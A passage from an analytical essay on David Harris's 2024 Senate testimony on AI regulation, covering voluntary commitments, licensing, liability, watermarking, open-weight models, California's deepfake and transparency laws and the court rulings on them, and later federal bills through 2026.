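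The model was still online the following August, when Harris was preparing to publish an article about it and asked the companies why. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face within days, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported. Harris told the senators that this was "perhaps in response to my outreach, perhaps not". But other copies remained on Hugging Face, and users then uploaded dozens more. Harris, who had worked in content moderation, asked why a host would accept a new upload under the name of a model with this history.

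He said he did not expect Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, to answer for it. She replied that she had not known about the copies and wanted to follow up with him. She also explained that identifying the images could itself break several laws, and that a clumsy search could remove material that should stay up. She wanted the government's help.

Mitchell described a real difficulty, but Harris had raised a different one. A host can block a model by name without inspecting any images. That would have taken little effort, but it would not have solved the problem, because users could get round the block by renaming their copies.

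The case supports Harris's view that signing commitments is a weak safeguard. It is less clear that it shows broken promises, because he did not list Runway, which was slow to act, among the signers. Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, citing child protection, and some users protested, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. But the older version was still available. Two days after the hearing, Harris told Axios (2024) it was amazing that companies producing and hosting image-based sexual abuse "appear to have faced no legal consequences". Possessing the images was already a crime, but he thought consequences for the companies behind the tools were missing.

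### What voluntary action can do

Companies can make and keep voluntary commitments while a legislature is still holding hearings. When Harris testified, the White House commitments were more than a year old, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework still had no published legislative text. Voluntary commitments can also outlast rules. President Biden's executive order on AI imposed some mandatory requirements, and his successor rescinded it, while the voluntary commitments remained in place.

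Companies also know their own systems better than legislators do. Wang and colleagues criticized the design of the commitments but acknowledged that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use the same one in countries with different laws. As an example of how a detailed rule can backfire, Mitchell said that a ban on inferring people's gender might prevent a developer from checking whether its model discriminates by gender. Her model cards had become common across the industry without any law of the kind Harris wanted.

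Companies also respond to threats to their reputation. Runway acted when a researcher with an article coming out asked it a question. According to Fortune (2024), Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that several companies had introduced new protections in the week before their chief executives appeared at a January 2024 Senate hearing on child safety. TikTok's chief executive stressed that his company's policies were older than that. This kind of pressure works, but it depends on outsiders paying attention, and in Durbin's example those outsiders were senators, who could also pass laws.

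Voluntary commitments can also prepare the way for binding rules. The companies that signed the White House document said they intended to follow it until regulation covering the same issues came into force. In 2025 California required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which several of them had already promised to do. A legislature can more easily require a practice once leading companies have shown it is possible, and those companies then have a reason to want their competitors held to it.

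## What laws did Harris ask for, and what became of them?

Harris asked Congress to license AI developers, make them liable for harm their products cause, and require them to mark what their systems generate. He also wanted more money for the federal AI Safety Institute and no exemption for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Two years later Congress had enacted none of the three main requests. California adopted a provenance law that Harris's organisation had sponsored, but a federal judge struck down both election deepfake laws he had helped to write.

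### Licensing

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 included licensing, liability and provenance. Harris told Senator Dick Durbin that he would have recommended the same three even if he had never read the framework.

The text that Senator Blumenthal's office released would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants.

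When Senator Kennedy asked what good a licence would do, Harris compared AI with law and medicine, where people who violate their profession's code can no longer practise. Kennedy then asked what the code for AI should contain. Harris said systems should be designed so that they can't harm people, don't discriminate and don't give incorrect advice that hurts someone. These are aims more than rules, because no developer could prove in advance that a chatbot would never give harmful advice, and a regulator could hardly withdraw a licence every time one did. The framework's conditions are more practical, because an inspector can check whether a company ran a test or reported an incident.

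Kennedy also asked whether the government would need an agency to enforce the code. Under the framework, an agency would do so, possibly with help from state attorneys general. Harris instead brought up Chinmayi Sharma, a Fordham law professor who had proposed a malpractice regime for engineers who develop AI. That would make individuals responsible, but it may be hard to determine whose negligence caused a failure when hundreds of people have worked on a model. Harris didn't say which approach he preferred.

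Any oversight body would need people who understand the technology. Durbin doubted that the government had them, and Harris reminded him of the botched launch of healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance site. Harris thought government pay was still too low, and that recruiting people who had already made their money in the private sector wouldn't work for long, so he wanted more money for the AI Safety Institute, a group in the Commerce Department that tested advanced models. Toner agreed about the money but said the hiring process also put people off.

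The main objection to licensing is that it could protect large companies from new competitors. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the record of a 2023 hearing on the framework, Microsoft's Brad Smith endorsed licences for advanced models. His support doesn't fully answer the objection, since Microsoft can afford paperwork that might put a start-up out of business. NVIDIA's William Dally accepted licences for some high-risk uses but wanted AI tools "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". Supporters can reply that training a model like GPT-4 costs so much that the paperwork would be a minor expense. This reply is weaker for the framework's other category, because a company selling facial recognition may be small.

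### Liability

The framework would let the oversight body take action against AI companies and let people who had been harmed sue them. It would also clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

Kennedy asked why existing tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, was inadequate. Harris let Toner answer. She said it was very unclear how the companies involved in an AI product should share responsibility, and that many experts thought liability had worked poorly for software security, the nearest comparison.

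Suppose one company trains a model, another adapts it for lending, and a bank uses it to refuse someone a loan unlawfully. Each can blame the other two, and the applicant may not be able to tell who is right. A statute could settle who pays. Kennedy's question still has some merit, because courts can work out such rules case by case, and a legislature that acts early may choose bad rules.

Section 230 is a stronger reason for legislation, because courts cannot rewrite it. At a 2026 Senate hearing described in IAPP's *Section 230 at 30*, one speaker argued that the law assumes active users and passive hosts. With generative AI, the user types a prompt, but the company has designed the model and chosen its training data. Daphne Keller of Stanford viewed the existing law more favourably, and several witnesses thought keeping it might be the least bad option for free speech.

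### Marking what AI makes

Harris wanted provenance data that was hard to remove. When Kennedy asked whether this simply meant telling people they were dealing with a robot, Harris described several techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A company tells users that they are talking to an AI system | A scammer won't do it |
| Visible watermark | A label on the content says that AI made it | Anyone can crop it out |
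| Hidden watermark | The generator puts a faint pattern in the pixels, sound or words | People need a detector to find it |
| Fingerprinting | A database stores an identifier for each known item, and software looks for matches | It misses items that nobody has added |

Kennedy called them all forms of notice and asked how an invisible one would help a consumer. Harris replied that it was harder to remove. That is true, but a hidden mark helps the public only if a platform or a free tool reads it and shows the result. Asked whether any company was giving proper notice, Harris named Google DeepMind's SynthID, a hidden watermark, and said, "Looks good. I haven't tested it."

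Mitchell supported hidden watermarks but called them "open research". Editing can damage them, and someone running a downloaded model may be able to switch off the part that adds them, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real. Marks could still identify a lot of content from popular tools whose users haven't tried to hide anything. The framework required them only for deepfakes, but Harris asked for them on AI-generated content in general.

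### Open-weight models

Harris warned Blumenthal that companies had pushed very hard to exempt open-source AI from the European Union's AI Act, and that Congress should expect the same request. He opposed any exemption. Once a developer releases a model's weights, he said, "you never get them back", as the surviving copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had shown.

Supporters of open models argue that they let researchers inspect AI and let small companies build on it without depending on a few suppliers. Dally told the 2023 hearing that it was too late to contain AI because many models and tools were already freely available around the world. Mitchell wanted lawmakers to recognise degrees of openness. For instance, a host can require people to identify themselves or complete training before they download a risky model.

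If the same law applied to open models, some of its rules could effectively ban them. A company can't promise to withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied, or guarantee that all of them will leave its watermark on. Harris may have been comfortable with an effective ban. In January 2025 he posted that the United States should perhaps stop giving away its most advanced models, and limit access to them as it does with sensitive nuclear, biomedical and chemical research (Harris, 2025).

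### "Shall", "may" and the lobbyists

Harris told the senators that lobbyists in California, some working for named companies and others "hiding behind industry groups", had persuaded legislators to replace "shall" with "may" in bills at the last moment. That change turns a duty, such as embedding provenance data, into permission to do something that was probably legal anyway. He said sponsors of bold bills would hear that the bills had no chance unless they weakened them, sometimes several times.

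He named no company, legislator or bill, so his claim is difficult to check. The practice he described is ordinary lobbying, and a company might have good reasons to oppose a particular duty. But the difference between voluntary and mandatory rules matters. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft federal AI law that covered provenance. It told a government agency to write standards, but these would be voluntary, according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026). The draft did contain one mandatory rule, which would require AI providers to let owners attach provenance information to their work and bar anyone from removing it.

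Another reason Harris wanted Congress to act was that California had a budget deficit and much smaller agencies than the federal government, so it would struggle to pay for licensing or enforce liability. He also thought the technology industry's presence in the state might make such laws harder to pass.

### Would clear rules help innovation?

Harris argued that companies benefit from clear "rules of the road". Without such rules, he said, companies would end up in court under decades-old statutes and tort law, or have to follow different laws in different states. Toner gave the example of banks, which developed better card security when rule changes made them pay for credit card fraud. Her example supports liability more than licensing, because the banks had to pay for the harm but could choose how to prevent it.

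Companies often agree that they want clear rules. Dally asked for "clear, stable, and thoughtful regulation", and Blumenthal complained that executives always favour regulation, "just not that regulation". The opposing argument is that badly chosen rules slow useful work and help foreign competitors. President Trump went further and found companies' requests for regulation suspicious, though Harris had taken them at face value. In a September 2026 post, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) linked to, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

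The complaint about differing state laws is also one of the main arguments for a federal law that would override them, including those Harris worked on in California.

### The election deepfake laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, the same day Harris told the Senate he hoped they would become law. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice, sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later sued too, and the court combined the cases.

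AB 2655 required large online platforms to block materially deceptive election content during set periods around an election and to label certain other content, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election material. It took effect immediately and allowed satire only with a disclaimer, which Kohls said would be too large to fit on his videos.

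Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he ruled that it violated the First Amendment. By the institute's account, he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and restricted far more speech than was needed to protect elections. He thought California had gone straight to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and rebuttals. He wrote that a compulsory label would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, noting that the state couldn't say whether Kohls's video broke it.

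The best argument for AB 2839 is that a convincing fake could appear the night before an election, when there may be no time for anyone to answer it. But the treatment of parody made the law hard to defend. The institute says the legislature, in coordination with Newsom's office, replaced an exception for satire with the label requirement. If so, a late change that made the bill stricter helped defeat it, the opposite of the weakening Harris complained about.

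Mendez struck down AB 2655 on 5 August 2025 for a different reason, which was that it conflicted with Section 230. He did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. Congress could therefore remove that obstacle by amending Section 230, or could pass a similar federal law. It could not remove the obstacle to AB 2839, because no statute can override the Constitution, and a federal copy of that law would face the same objections.

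California appealed in September 2025. In January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported. X replied that Section 230 protects a platform's decisions about what to publish. Kohls and other plaintiffs argued that the law also violated the First Amendment, so the appeals court could decide that question, which Mendez left open. The last filing on the institute's case page is the plaintiffs' answer from March 2026.

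Other states have had similar trouble. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge found a Montana law probably unconstitutional, although it required only disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections that month.

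### California's transparency law

Harris had more success with AB 853, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists Harris's organisation, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, as the bill's source. He testified for the bill in both houses. The Assembly passed it by 58 votes to 2.

AB 853 amended California's earlier AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI developers to offer a free tool for checking whether their systems made or altered a piece of content. The amendment postponed this duty from January to August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). From January 2027, AB 853 also requires large platforms to check posts for provenance data. They must show users whether AI made or changed the content and let them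 inspect the data instead of stripping it out, according to CalMatters' *AB 853*. This deals with Kennedy's objection to invisible marks, because platforms must make the information visible.

Two other provisions address problems Harris raised in the Senate. Sites that host AI models may not distribute noncompliant systems, so hosts share responsibility with developers for missing marks. Makers of cameras and recorders must build in hidden provenance data by default, which lets people check that a recording is real even when fakes carry no watermark. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. Unlike AB 2655, the law doesn't require platforms to remove anything, which should make it easier to defend on free-speech grounds, though the Montana case shows that compulsory labels can fail too.

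In *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together*, Liebert and Harris (2025) called that year's progress incremental and complained of "furious opposition from some in the tech industry". There was less progress on liability. In June 2025 Harris and Jonathan Mehta Stein criticised the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom had commissioned from outside experts, for giving legislators no clear guidance on how to write a liability law.

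### Congress after the hearing

Blumenthal had hoped to turn the framework into legislation by the end of 2023, and at the 2024 hearing he still expected to have the text "very, very shortly". AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* lists it as a proposal that was never enacted. Blumenthal and Hawley turned to narrower bills, mainly S. 2938, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. In September 2026, two years after Harris's hearing, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender linked the new interest in AI bills to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

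Other parts of the framework also reappeared. PYMNTS reported that Blackburn's draft borrowed from a Durbin bill that would let users or the government sue over deaths, injuries and financial losses caused by AI models. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, which would require AI companions to identify themselves to users as non-human. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley was also planning a bill to make companies liable for attacks by AI agents, and that this position put him at odds with much of his party. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers, a subject Harris had not discussed.

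Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which senators had introduced before Harris testified, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers one of the harms Harris described, but it applies after someone has posted an image and does not make the developer of the image generator liable.

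In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for national security and for helping American companies compete. It continued to test models, but under voluntary agreements with companies, so it was not the licensing body Harris had in mind.

Meanwhile, opponents of state AI laws tried to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

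A Senate draft that September proposed a bigger trade-off. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The power to block a model is close to what Harris wanted from licensing. Depending on its final wording, though, the bill could override AB 853, the only law he had helped to pass that was still standing. The House then recessed until after the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that it would not act on AI before then.
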